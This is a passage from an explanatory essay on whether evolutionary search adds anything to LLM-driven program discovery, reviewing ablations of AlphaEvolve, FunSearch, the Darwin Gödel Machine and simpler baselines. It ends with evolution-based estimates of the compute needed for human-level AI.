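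The case is slightly different if the model succeeds once in 50 attempts. The chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is about 98%, but a user who picked one of the 200 programs at random would get a working one only 2% of the time. The evaluator is therefore very valuable, because it identifies a working program. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, selection by the evaluator explains which program the user ends up with, and the model's ability explains why that program exists. Selection has acted as de Vries's sieve, and the search did not need a second generation.

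### OpenAI's search for a Navier–Stokes proof

A search that passes on intermediate results but has no clear parents and offspring is harder to judge. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a system of AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The agents answered that it can if a smooth outside force acts on it.

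The written proof still needs checking. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a programming language in which software can verify every logical step. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the two versions differ. For example, an estimate in the written proof requires four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and reaches its result differently. They accept that the Lean code supports the theorem, but say the written proof needs ordinary peer review and make no claim about whether it is correct. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The Clay Institute considers awarding a prize only after publication, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance (TVP World, *OpenAI claims AI solved a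 Millennium Prize math problem*).

Lo and Zhao write that the search "resembles evolution" because the system generated variants, kept promising ones and passed useful information to later attempts. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives more detail. The company gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, asking some to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to disprove it. It also set easier problems, and nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours solved one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts.

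The groups tried various approaches. OpenAI later used its coding system, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the solution, with around 10,000 agents running at once, had received this kind of guidance. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

The comparison with evolution is reasonable but loose. The approaches varied, and later work built on earlier results. But OpenAI does not describe groups leaving different numbers of offspring, or new groups that resembled one parent group more than the others. The existing groups seem to have kept working and learned from one another, as scientists do. The consolidated prompts are closer to the horizontal copying discussed earlier than to reproduction. As OpenAI describes it, the search does not clearly meet the minimal conditions for evolution.

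Retained results may still have been essential. The winning group started with the Euler solution and the other groups' insights, which could have made the final proof far more likely. Selection plays a substantive role in evolution through this same effect, which can occur without reproduction. But OpenAI also devoted more agents to Navier–Stokes and switched to a further trained version of its model during the effort, and either change could explain the success. The company reports no comparison in which the same model used the same amount of computation without the shared results.

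Earlier human work also did much to make the proof possible. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents' proof relied heavily on a method developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one in which the speed becomes infinite, but the outside force they needed was not smooth.

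There was also a possible backup cause. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using AI models on closely related problems, and they announced their own results 12 hours before OpenAI did. On 20 November they claimed that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force, although according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the Lean code proves the real problem. Even if they would soon have solved the version with an outside force, OpenAI's agents still produced the September proof. Nor would Buckmaster and Alpöge's success show whether OpenAI's agents needed one another's intermediate results, which only further runs of the same system could show.

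## Experiments that take selection or ancestry out of the search

Researchers can apply the counterfactual test to a real system by removing part of its search loop. Without ancestry, every attempt starts from the original program, and selection only picks the best program at the end. Without selection, later attempts still build on earlier ones, but a high score no longer improves a program's chance of becoming a parent. Many published experiments remove both at once, so they show whether the loop helps but not which part of it helps.

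### AlphaEvolve without evolution

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on finding faster ways to multiply matrices and on the kissing number problem. The kissing number problem is to fit as many spheres as possible around a central sphere of the same size so that all touch it and none overlap. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record.

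The version without evolution gave the language model the same initial program every time. Results were averaged over three runs with different random seeds, and the versions were compared at the same share of the computing budget. The full system did better on both tasks.

AlphaEvolve also did worse on both tasks when its prompts contained no background on the problem. On matrix multiplication, it also did worse when it used only a small language model, could edit only one function instead of the whole file, or could not revise the instructions in its own prompts. Novikov and colleagues plot average progress, not how often each version broke a record, so it is unclear whether the version without evolution would have caught up with a larger budget.

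AlphaEvolve's mathematical runs suggest why ancestry could help. In many of them, each new search routine started from the best object an earlier routine had found. The final object often came from a series of specialised routines, with early ones making large improvements to a crude start and later ones making fine adjustments. Without ancestry, a single routine has to do both within its time limit.

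### FunSearch

A similar test of FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, gave more detailed results. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how FunSearch fills in the missing part of a program. To find a large set of points that obeys some rule, for example, the user writes an evaluator and a "skeleton", a program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that does not break the rule. The language model writes only the function that sets the priorities.

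For each prompt, FunSearch draws two earlier versions of this function from one island, favouring high scores and short code, and lists them from worse to better. The model then writes the next version in the series. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, it found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before, but only 4 of 140 runs found it.

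The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* compares several versions of FunSearch on an easier, related problem. The aim was to find a complete "admissible set", which describes how to combine small cap sets into larger ones. The complete set has 3,003 members. Each version had five runs of about 2.5 million programs.

| Version | Runs that found the complete set |
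|---|---|
| Full FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution (the initial prompt every time) | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |

These counts are weak evidence. If the full system and the version without evolution were equally good, and two of their ten combined runs succeeded, both successes would come from the full system 22% of the time. The average size of the sets is more informative. The version with one island still found large sets, while removing evolution or the skeleton reduced the average size much more.

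The researchers also kept the search loop and replaced the language model with random mutations. They designed the mutations by hand and adjusted them so that they could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs. After more than 50 million programs, every run was still at least 240 members short of the complete set. So neither the model nor the evolutionary loop could find the complete set alone.

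Romera-Paredes and colleagues explain that the model's suggestions improve only slightly on the programs in the prompt, and that the search turns these small gains into a discovery. These are the conditions in which selection matters. But they used a fast model from 2023, and a stronger one might need fewer generations.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. It is partly named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with tests.

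The search starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system chooses a parent from an archive of agents. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement, such as a better editing tool. The parent then makes this change to its own code, producing a new agent. The language model that powers the agents stays the same.

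The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Selection happens when the system chooses parents. Each agent's chance is proportional to

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

Suppose the archive contains three agents. The first solves 50% of its tasks and has no children, the second also solves 50% but has four children, and the third solves 20% and has none. Their chances of being the next parent are about 77%, 15% and 7%. The rule favours agents that solve more tasks and have fewer children, but it never excludes a weak agent.

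Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds. On SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real Python projects, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a collection of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also tested three altered versions of the system on a subset of each benchmark.

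| Version | Who makes the changes, and to which agent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | No changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | Each parent changes itself | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No self-modification | The starting agent changes agents from the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy choice of parent | The best agent changes itself | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | The newest working agent changes itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |

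The version without an archive still had ancestry, because each agent descended from the one before. But the newest agent became the parent whatever its score, and the version made almost no progress. Zhang and colleagues explain that one bad change makes later improvements harder, because an agent that is worse at coding has to write them.

The version without self-modification improved by 19 percentage points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Most of the improvement therefore did not require agents to rewrite themselves.

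The greedy version suggests that too much selection can also hurt. In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, the agents from rounds 4 and 56 scored below their parents, but later descendants outscored every earlier agent. The successful lineage in Avida also passed through harmful changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) briefly describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which builds on this idea by guiding the search with a measure of each agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants.

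These comparisons have few repeats. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. One SWE-bench run takes about two weeks, and they seem to have run each altered version only once. The full system and the greedy version differ by only four of the 50 Polyglot tasks.

The gains also varied when the researchers put a different language model inside the finished agents. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, changing the model reduced the gain to about one point. Much of the Polyglot improvement was therefore probably specific to the original model.

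None of the three versions removes ancestry from the search. A fourth version would be useful, in which 80 changes are each made independently to the starting agent and the same tests are used to pick the best resulting agent.

### Simple methods with the same budget

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared established systems with two much simpler methods. The first, independent sampling, is best-of-n sampling in which the model writes every program from scratch.

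In the second method, sequential sampling, the prompt for each new program contains programs drawn at random from those in the previous generation that ran successfully. On the mathematical problems, each generation had 20 programs, each prompt contained three earlier ones with their scores, and the search started over after ten generations. This method keeps ancestry, and the model can learn from the scores, but a high score does not improve a program's chance of becoming a parent. Some selection remains, because programs that crash cannot become parents.

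Gideoni and colleagues compared these methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and with AIDE, a system for machine-learning competitions.

| Tasks | Equal limit for each task | Evolutionary system | Independent sampling did at least as well | Sequential sampling did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | On 4 | On 6 |
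| 10 hard optimisation problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | On 8 | On 8 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | On 2 | On 6 |

The results for machine-learning competitions suggest that ancestry helps, but they show little benefit from selection by score. Independent sampling usually did worse than AIDE, while sequential sampling did about as well as AIDE and beat independent sampling in seven of the ten competitions. Even the independent programs were not single attempts, because the model repeatedly debugged each one until it ran.

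On the optimisation problems, both simple methods usually beat ShinkaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve may waste attempts by editing programs instead of rewriting them, or that building each program on earlier ones may lead it towards poor solutions.

The comparison was reasonably fair to ShinkaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues gave every method the same prompts on the mathematical problems and adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings to improve its results. Robert Lange, one of its developers, helped with the runs. But Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem, and it used a mixture of strong and cheap models while the simple methods used only the strongest. They could not run AlphaEvolve, but sequential sampling matched or beat its published results on four of the nine problems, probably with a much smaller budget.

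*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) disputes how strong these simple methods are, because they did not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any domain. It proposes a simple form of hill climbing and reports that this does better than repeated sampling and evolution. If that result holds up, it is evidence that the search benefits from selection and ancestry but does not need a complicated population.

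Other experiments find an advantage for evolution. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a search for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among different services. It is one of the cleaner tests, because each method had ten runs and every run had the same budget of 64 proposals. All runs used the same language model, evaluator and task description. Independent prompting improved little after its first few proposals, but the evolutionary searches, which made 16 initial programs and then 12 rounds of four mutations, kept improving.

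*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports similar comparisons on packing circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. With 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result. With 26, a plainer evolutionary search needed more than twice as many evaluations as the full system to reach the same result. Showing the model other programs as inspiration was enough to beat AlphaEvolve, but showing it a program's own ancestors was not. The useful information in a prompt may therefore come from other lineages.

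Some of these disagreements may come from the choice of budget. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) tested three evolutionary methods on five tasks, varying the number of independent runs and the length of each run. The ranking of the methods changed with the budget. On one task, the method that looked worst with a single run was the best with 40. On another, the best run length was well below the usual one, and the extra computation would have been better used for more runs. A comparison at one budget can therefore mislead, even if every method gets the same budget.

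### An earlier dispute about random search

Researchers in neural architecture search, which automates the design of neural networks, had a similar dispute several years earlier. In 2018 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search for designing image classifiers. All three methods chose from the same range of designs and tested 20,000 networks in each run. Evolution and reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy, and both beat random search.

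In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that a well-designed random search could match or beat ENAS, a leading method based on reinforcement learning. Their result strengthened a wider suspicion that researchers had chosen such good ranges of designs to search that the search method hardly mattered, although the result was not a direct test of evolution.

For NAS-Bench-101, one of the better benchmarks that followed, Chris Ying and colleagues trained all of the roughly 423,000 networks in one range of designs and published the results in a table. Other researchers could then simulate a search by looking up scores, which made hundreds of repeat runs practical. Evolution beat random search in these tests. Nobody can make such a table for the programs a language model might write, because the number of possible programs is unlimited.

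### Prompts, known answers and evaluators

The result of a comparison may reflect the help people gave a system rather than its search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles includes the best known result and advice on where to put large and small circles. In Gideoni and colleagues' tests, ShinkaEvolve reached its developers' published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. The same advice made both simple methods worse, perhaps because its author had written it to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes.

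The model's training data may also have contained an answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that language models have probably been trained on SWE-bench tasks. Gideoni and colleagues reduced this problem by using models whose training data ended months before AlphaEvolve's results came out. Newer models may have been trained on those results. If a model has memorized a good arrangement of circles, it can produce that arrangement at the first attempt, and ancestry will seem unnecessary.

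The way people set up a problem can matter more than the search. One of the nine mathematical problems is to lower a bound in an "uncertainty inequality". AlphaEvolve lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and so did every method that Gideoni and colleagues tried. They then rewrote the problem to allow a wider range of functions, and all the methods reached 0.3482. This improvement was about 20 times as large as the one from the original search. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that guided it to valid solutions.

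When the evaluator is noisy, selection can favor programs that were only lucky. Gideoni and colleagues also compared searches for "scaffolds", programs that call a language model several times to solve competition mathematics problems. The scaffolds that looked best during the search did more than 10 percentage points worse on new problems. The new problems were probably harder, but a simple hand-designed scaffold that takes the most common of several answers lost only about 5 points on them.

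Suppose 50 scaffolds are equally good, but random variation typically changes each score by 3 points. The highest score will be about 7 points too high on average. When Gideoni and colleagues tested the chosen scaffolds more times, ShinkaEvolve's had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, success depended too little on the candidates' own traits for selection to improve them much.

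### Where retained ancestry has mattered

Ancestry has helped most clearly when a good program needs more improvements than the model usually makes at once, and partial progress raises the score. FunSearch's admissible sets are the best example, because a slightly larger set always scores higher. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best with this kind of detailed score. They exclude the search for proofs because it is unclear how to score a partly successful proof. The mobile-network programs also improved over successive rounds, and access to earlier programs helped in the machine-learning competitions.

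Pelleriti and colleagues took prompts that had led to large improvements in recorded evolutionary runs, including the earlier programs in them, and gave them to models again. The models almost never wrote the same program, but they usually wrote a different one that recovered a substantial part of its score. This suggests that the prompt a run had built up mattered more than one lucky edit. Still, the runs used ancestry inefficiently, since about 30% of the lines they added were identical to lines they had deleted.

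The evidence on kissing numbers is mixed. AlphaEvolve did better with evolution than without it. But in 11 dimensions, on a budget of $20, independent and sequential sampling both found 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found 402, all far below AlphaEvolve's 593. Ancestry may help on this problem only when the budget is larger, or when the search passes on the best arrangement as well as the code.

Ancestry has made little difference when the task is mainly to adjust a few numbers. The original uncertainty problem had only three numbers to choose, and every method found the same bound. Pelleriti and colleagues took single programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their numerical settings with a standard optimisation method. The tuned program was often at least as good as the run's final program, so tuning could have replaced many of the later generations.

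Ancestry also does not help when the model cannot produce more useful ideas. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a search for programs that predict the properties of molecules. Using only the language model's knowledge, the search raised the score from 0.791 to 0.797 in the first generation and never improved on that. When the system could also look up outside research, it reached 0.815 in the fifth generation.

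## What biological evolution's record says about the cost of reaching AI this way

Natural selection produced human brains without planning. Several writers have concluded that engineers, who can plan, should be able to build a machine as intelligent as a person before long. Some of them also expect that people could do it by running an evolutionary search. How much the natural record supports either conclusion depends on how lucky evolution was and how much computing it would take to repeat the process.

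### The argument and its premises

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version of this argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He reasons that evolution has limited time and resources, so designing something as good as what it has built cannot be impossibly difficult. He compares AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible, and people surpassed them within a few decades of building working aircraft.

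The comparison with biological evolution is better evidence that AI is possible than of when it will arrive. People watched birds fly for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. Moravec thought that the computers of 1976 were up to a million times too slow for human-level AI, that engineers could close this gap in ten years, and that machines might match people soon afterwards.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, states the argument in two premises:

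1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.

Here "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" means within centuries. Chalmers supports the second premise by pointing out that evolution worked without intelligence or forethought, so people should be able to do the same much faster. A critic could reply that evolution had supernatural help or enormous luck. To meet this objection, Chalmers adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise more plausible, but anyone who thinks evolution was extraordinarily lucky will now reject the first.

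*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates this reasoning into two arguments, both of which assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. In the first, evolution's success is evidence that intelligence is not extremely hard to design by any method. This argument also needs a premise about how good engineers are at finding designs, and the evidence for that premise cannot come from evolution. In the second, people will be able to run an evolutionary search as powerful as the natural one, which requires a premise about computing power.

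### Beyond the human level

Chalmers also argues that some ways of building AI would soon lead to machines more intelligent than any person. He calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Copying a human brain in software is not clearly extendible, because a more accurate copy would not be more intelligent than the original. He thinks evolutionary search is extendible, because people could improve the algorithm or run it for longer.

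The computer scientist Drew McDermott disagrees, as Awret (2012) notes in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a symposium on Chalmers's article. In his 2012 reply to the symposium, Chalmers answers that this step needs only a small extension, from human level to somewhat above it, not unlimited improvement.

Even a small extension requires an evaluator that can still tell better from worse at that level. This is easy for some tasks, since a computer can time an algorithm that no person could have written. It is much harder for tasks such as giving political advice, where people might not recognise an answer better than their own. If they can't, running the search for longer would not help, because selection has no differences to act on. Evolution stopped for this reason in the pole-balancing experiment described earlier, once all the networks could keep the pole up.

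### Was evolution lucky?

Anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, in which how observers get their evidence guarantees what they will find. Similarly, a survey of lottery winners would find that they had all won, whatever the odds.

Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. Under "Non-hard Intelligence", most planets with life eventually develop human-level intelligence. Under "Hard Intelligence", only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both cases, every civilisation would find that evolution had produced its ancestors. Whether our own existence favours one possibility over the other depends on an unsettled philosophical question with two leading answers.

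Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers in some group, such as all intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption, they should also treat their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to show how adding self-indication to self-sampling changes the result. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. With self-sampling alone, you start with heads and tails equally likely. Everyone would be in such a room after heads but only 1% of people after tails, so your room number makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. With self-indication added, you start with tails 100 times as likely,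 because it creates 100 times as many people. Your room number then cancels this out, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

Suppose a million planets have life, and intelligence evolves either on half of them or on only one. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, self-sampling leaves them equal, because in both cases every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet. Self-indication makes the first hypothesis 500,000 times as likely as the second, assuming civilisations are about the same size.

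The self-indication assumption therefore gives the evolutionary argument strong support, perhaps too strong. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that it would outweigh scientific evidence favouring Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one. It also implies that anyone who thinks the universe might contain infinitely many observers like us should become certain that it does. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the assumption, but a forecast shouldn't rest on a conclusion about biology that hardly any biological evidence could change, so it is safer to ask what the evidence shows without the assumption.

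### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, among our own ancestors, not that we would find intelligent animals on other branches of the tree of life. Convergent evolution, where separate lineages develop the same ability, therefore provides evidence that is not distorted in this way.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants also became intelligent after their lineages separated from ours, about 300 million and 100 million years ago respectively. Getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal therefore probably did not take extraordinary luck.

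In a set of slides, Shulman lists three possibilities that this evidence does not rule out. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. There may instead be a hard step between the intelligence of a crow or a chimpanzee and that of a human. Or the common ancestor may by luck have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, which all these animals inherited. Shulman and Bostrom add that an octopus's brain may work in a way that could never reach human-level intelligence, just as a chess program's methods do not extend to other tasks.

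Only humans have developed a technological civilisation, and *Children of time* (Mussini, 2023) notes that estimates of the number of alien civilisations often treat this as a one-off event. But the lack of a second such species on Earth is weak evidence that the last step to technological civilisation was hard, because the first species to take it may prevent others from following, for example by driving them extinct, as humans have already done to many species.

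The timing of evolution provides separate evidence, from which the physicist Brandon Carter concluded that intelligence is probably rare. Intelligence took about four billion years to appear on a planet that may be habitable for only five or six billion. If it typically appeared much faster, we would probably have found ourselves on a younger planet. If it typically takes far longer than planets stay habitable, the few planets where it does appear could get it late in their habitable period, as Earth did.

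The same reasoning limits how many improbable steps there were. Call a step "hard" if it would take longer on average than the planet's whole habitable period. If intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order, the chance of completing them all by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period of length T, the share that have succeeded by time t is therefore

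share = (t / T)ⁿ

On Earth, t was about four fifths of T.

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that succeed this early |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | About 2 in 10 billion |

If intelligence required dozens of hard steps, it would almost always appear just before the planet became uninhabitable. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there were probably fewer than eight, and at most one in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

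However, the calculation does not limit how hard each step was. The economist Robin Hanson compares the steps to locks that a person must pick by trial and error within an hour. Among those who succeed, a lock that would normally take 100 hours takes about as long as one that would normally take ten. Similarly, we could not tell from Earth's history whether a single step had odds of one in a trillion.

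For AI, it matters which steps in evolution were hard. Engineers do not have to repeat the origin of life. They might have to repeat the origin of nervous systems that could grow into large brains, though they can study existing brains for clues. Convergent evolution provides no evidence about how hard either step was, because all intelligent animals share both.

### The bill for a repeat

If intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, people could in principle produce it by repeating the process on computers. Shulman and Bostrom count neurons to estimate how much computation this would take, because evaluating candidates is usually the most computationally demanding part of an evolutionary search, and evaluating an intelligent animal means simulating its brain.

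"How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence? Evolutionary Arguments and Selection Effects" estimates the computing power needed to simulate the evolution of nervous systems. It starts with 10¹⁹ insects, each with the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplies the total of 10²⁴ neurons by ten to cover all other animals. Simulating a neuron for one second takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations with a very simple model, over a million with a realistic one, and up to ten billion with a highly detailed one. Models that treat groups of neurons together need far fewer than 1,000. The paper calculates that a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. However, the least demanding model it mentions needs about one operation per neuron per second, which would put the lower end nearer 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of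 the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and the paper concludes that even another century of progress at recent rates would not close the gap.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the world. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation. Cotra assumes that the average ancestor had a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, and that it performed about 10,000 operations per second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any time, and about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, the total is

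10⁴ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations

Cotra calls this the "evolution anchor". It is one of six comparisons with biology in the report and gets a weight of only 10%, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*. Another comparison, the "lifetime anchor", is based on the computation one human brain performs while growing up. At Cotra's rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 32 years, though Cotra assumed that training an AI would take thousands of times more.

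The table compares these figures with those for training language models. Multiplying Shulman and Bostrom's range by the number of seconds in a year gives a total.

| What the figure counts | Total operations |
|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁴ |
| Training PaLM, a Google language model, in 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| The largest training runs of 2025, by public estimates | About 5 × 10²⁶ |
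| All nervous systems since the first neurons (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| All nervous systems over a billion years (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |

Cotra's total of 10⁴¹ operations is about 200 trillion times as large as the biggest of these training runs. Newer runs are probably larger, but even if they were a hundred times larger, Cotra's total would still be about two trillion times their size. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would be nearly 120 years before 10⁴¹ operations cost as little as the largest runs of 2025, and Cotra expected the price to stop falling long before then.

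These totals leave out the animals' environment. Sempere objects that neurons respond to what an animal sees and touches, so a computer would have to simulate the surroundings too. This could add very little computation for a world like that of the video game Minecraft, or an enormous amount for a planet with a realistic atmosphere. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists such criticisms, including an estimate that simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take 10⁶⁰ operations. A reader of Sempere's post on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the search might need only simple games, played for an enormously long time. Simulating the neurons alone takes 10²⁵ operations per simulated second, so a fairly elaborate game would add little to the total.

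A search could also need more computation if intelligence evolved on Earth by luck. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, a search would need about a million repeats of Earth's history on average, and Cotra's total would rise to 10⁴⁷.

### What engineers can skip

Nobody would repeat all of evolution's search to build AI. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), apparently by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, responds to an early draft of Moravec's paper and points out that evolution seems to have spent most of its time on very simple organisms. It adds that evolution could not reach some possible designs, so engineers may have options that evolution lacked.

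Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons to expect that an artificial search would need much less computation than natural evolution did. Computers run on electricity, so engineers do not have to evolve a metabolism. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. It often acted against intelligence, because large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. A programmer could avoid those mutations, reward intelligence directly, and give each candidate a short reasoning test instead of waiting for it to live out a lifetime.

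Shulman and Bostrom say that an evolutionary search could need 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵ times less computation than biological evolution, and that they have no good way to choose between these figures. The largest looks doubtful next to Cotra's total of 10⁴¹ operations. Dividing that total by 10²⁵ leaves 10¹⁶ operations, which the supercomputer of 2012 could perform in one second. Researchers have run much larger evolutionary searches without getting anything close to human intelligence, so either the possible reduction is far smaller or nobody has found the set-up that would achieve it.

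Every shortcut also weakens the evidence that the search would work, because evolution's success supports a shortened search only to the extent that the search resembles evolution in whatever made it succeed. Evolution produced intelligence on a planet with predators, parasites, weather and rivals of the same species, and we do not know which of these were necessary. In the Avida experiment, the hardest function never evolved without rewards for simpler ones. Someone who replaces the natural world with a series of intelligence tests might remove an equally important intermediate step without noticing. Pigliucci's complaint about artificial selection matters here for the same reason.

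In his 2012 reply, Chalmers responds to the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky's argument that natural evolution might be too complex to reproduce. He says people need only a process "relevantly similar" to it, which could reach intelligence by a very different route. He would be surprised if intelligence required complexity that people could not reproduce within centuries, but admits that he has no decisive argument. Because of these doubts and the selection effect, he relies mainly on the prospect of simulating a human brain and only secondarily on the evolutionary argument.

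### After gradient descent

When Moravec and Chalmers wrote, the evolutionary argument mattered mostly as a reason to think human-level AI was possible. Chalmers said in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Language models trained by gradient descent can now write complex programs and contribute to research mathematics. Forecasters can study what these systems do and how fast they improve, which gives them more direct evidence about AI than the evolution of animals does.

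These models also make it less likely that AI will require as much computation as evolution did. Cotra's evolution anchor assumes that AI training methods are about as efficient as natural selection, but gradient descent gets far more information from each step. The largest training runs have used several hundred times as many operations as Cotra's figure for a growing human brain, but only a tiny fraction of the figure for evolution. The abilities of the resulting models are therefore evidence that much of what people wanted from AI did not require computation on evolution's scale.

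A language model also starts with knowledge that evolution did not produce directly. Natural selection built brains that could learn, and people then spent thousands of years producing the knowledge that language models get from text. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a brain that updates itself twice a second does so about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. He calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn passes into culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He concludes that how evolution led to human abilities is a very bad guide to how training leads to AI abilities. His numbers are rough, but they show why it is difficult to compare the two processes.

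The evolution anchor can still serve as a cautious upper limit for someone who thinks current methods will stall, though the limit is loose because it leaves out the environment and the possibility of luck. It is a poor basis for predicting a date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 review by John Crox, which found that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, a measure that combines the amount of computing with improvements in algorithms.

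The estimates matter most for a search that starts from nothing, with random networks in a simulated world. AlphaEvolve starts with a language model trained on human writing, so the computation needed to evolve a brain is a poor guide to how much such a search will need. Its success also does little to support the original argument, because the model that writes its variants already contains much of what natural selection and human culture took a long time to produce.

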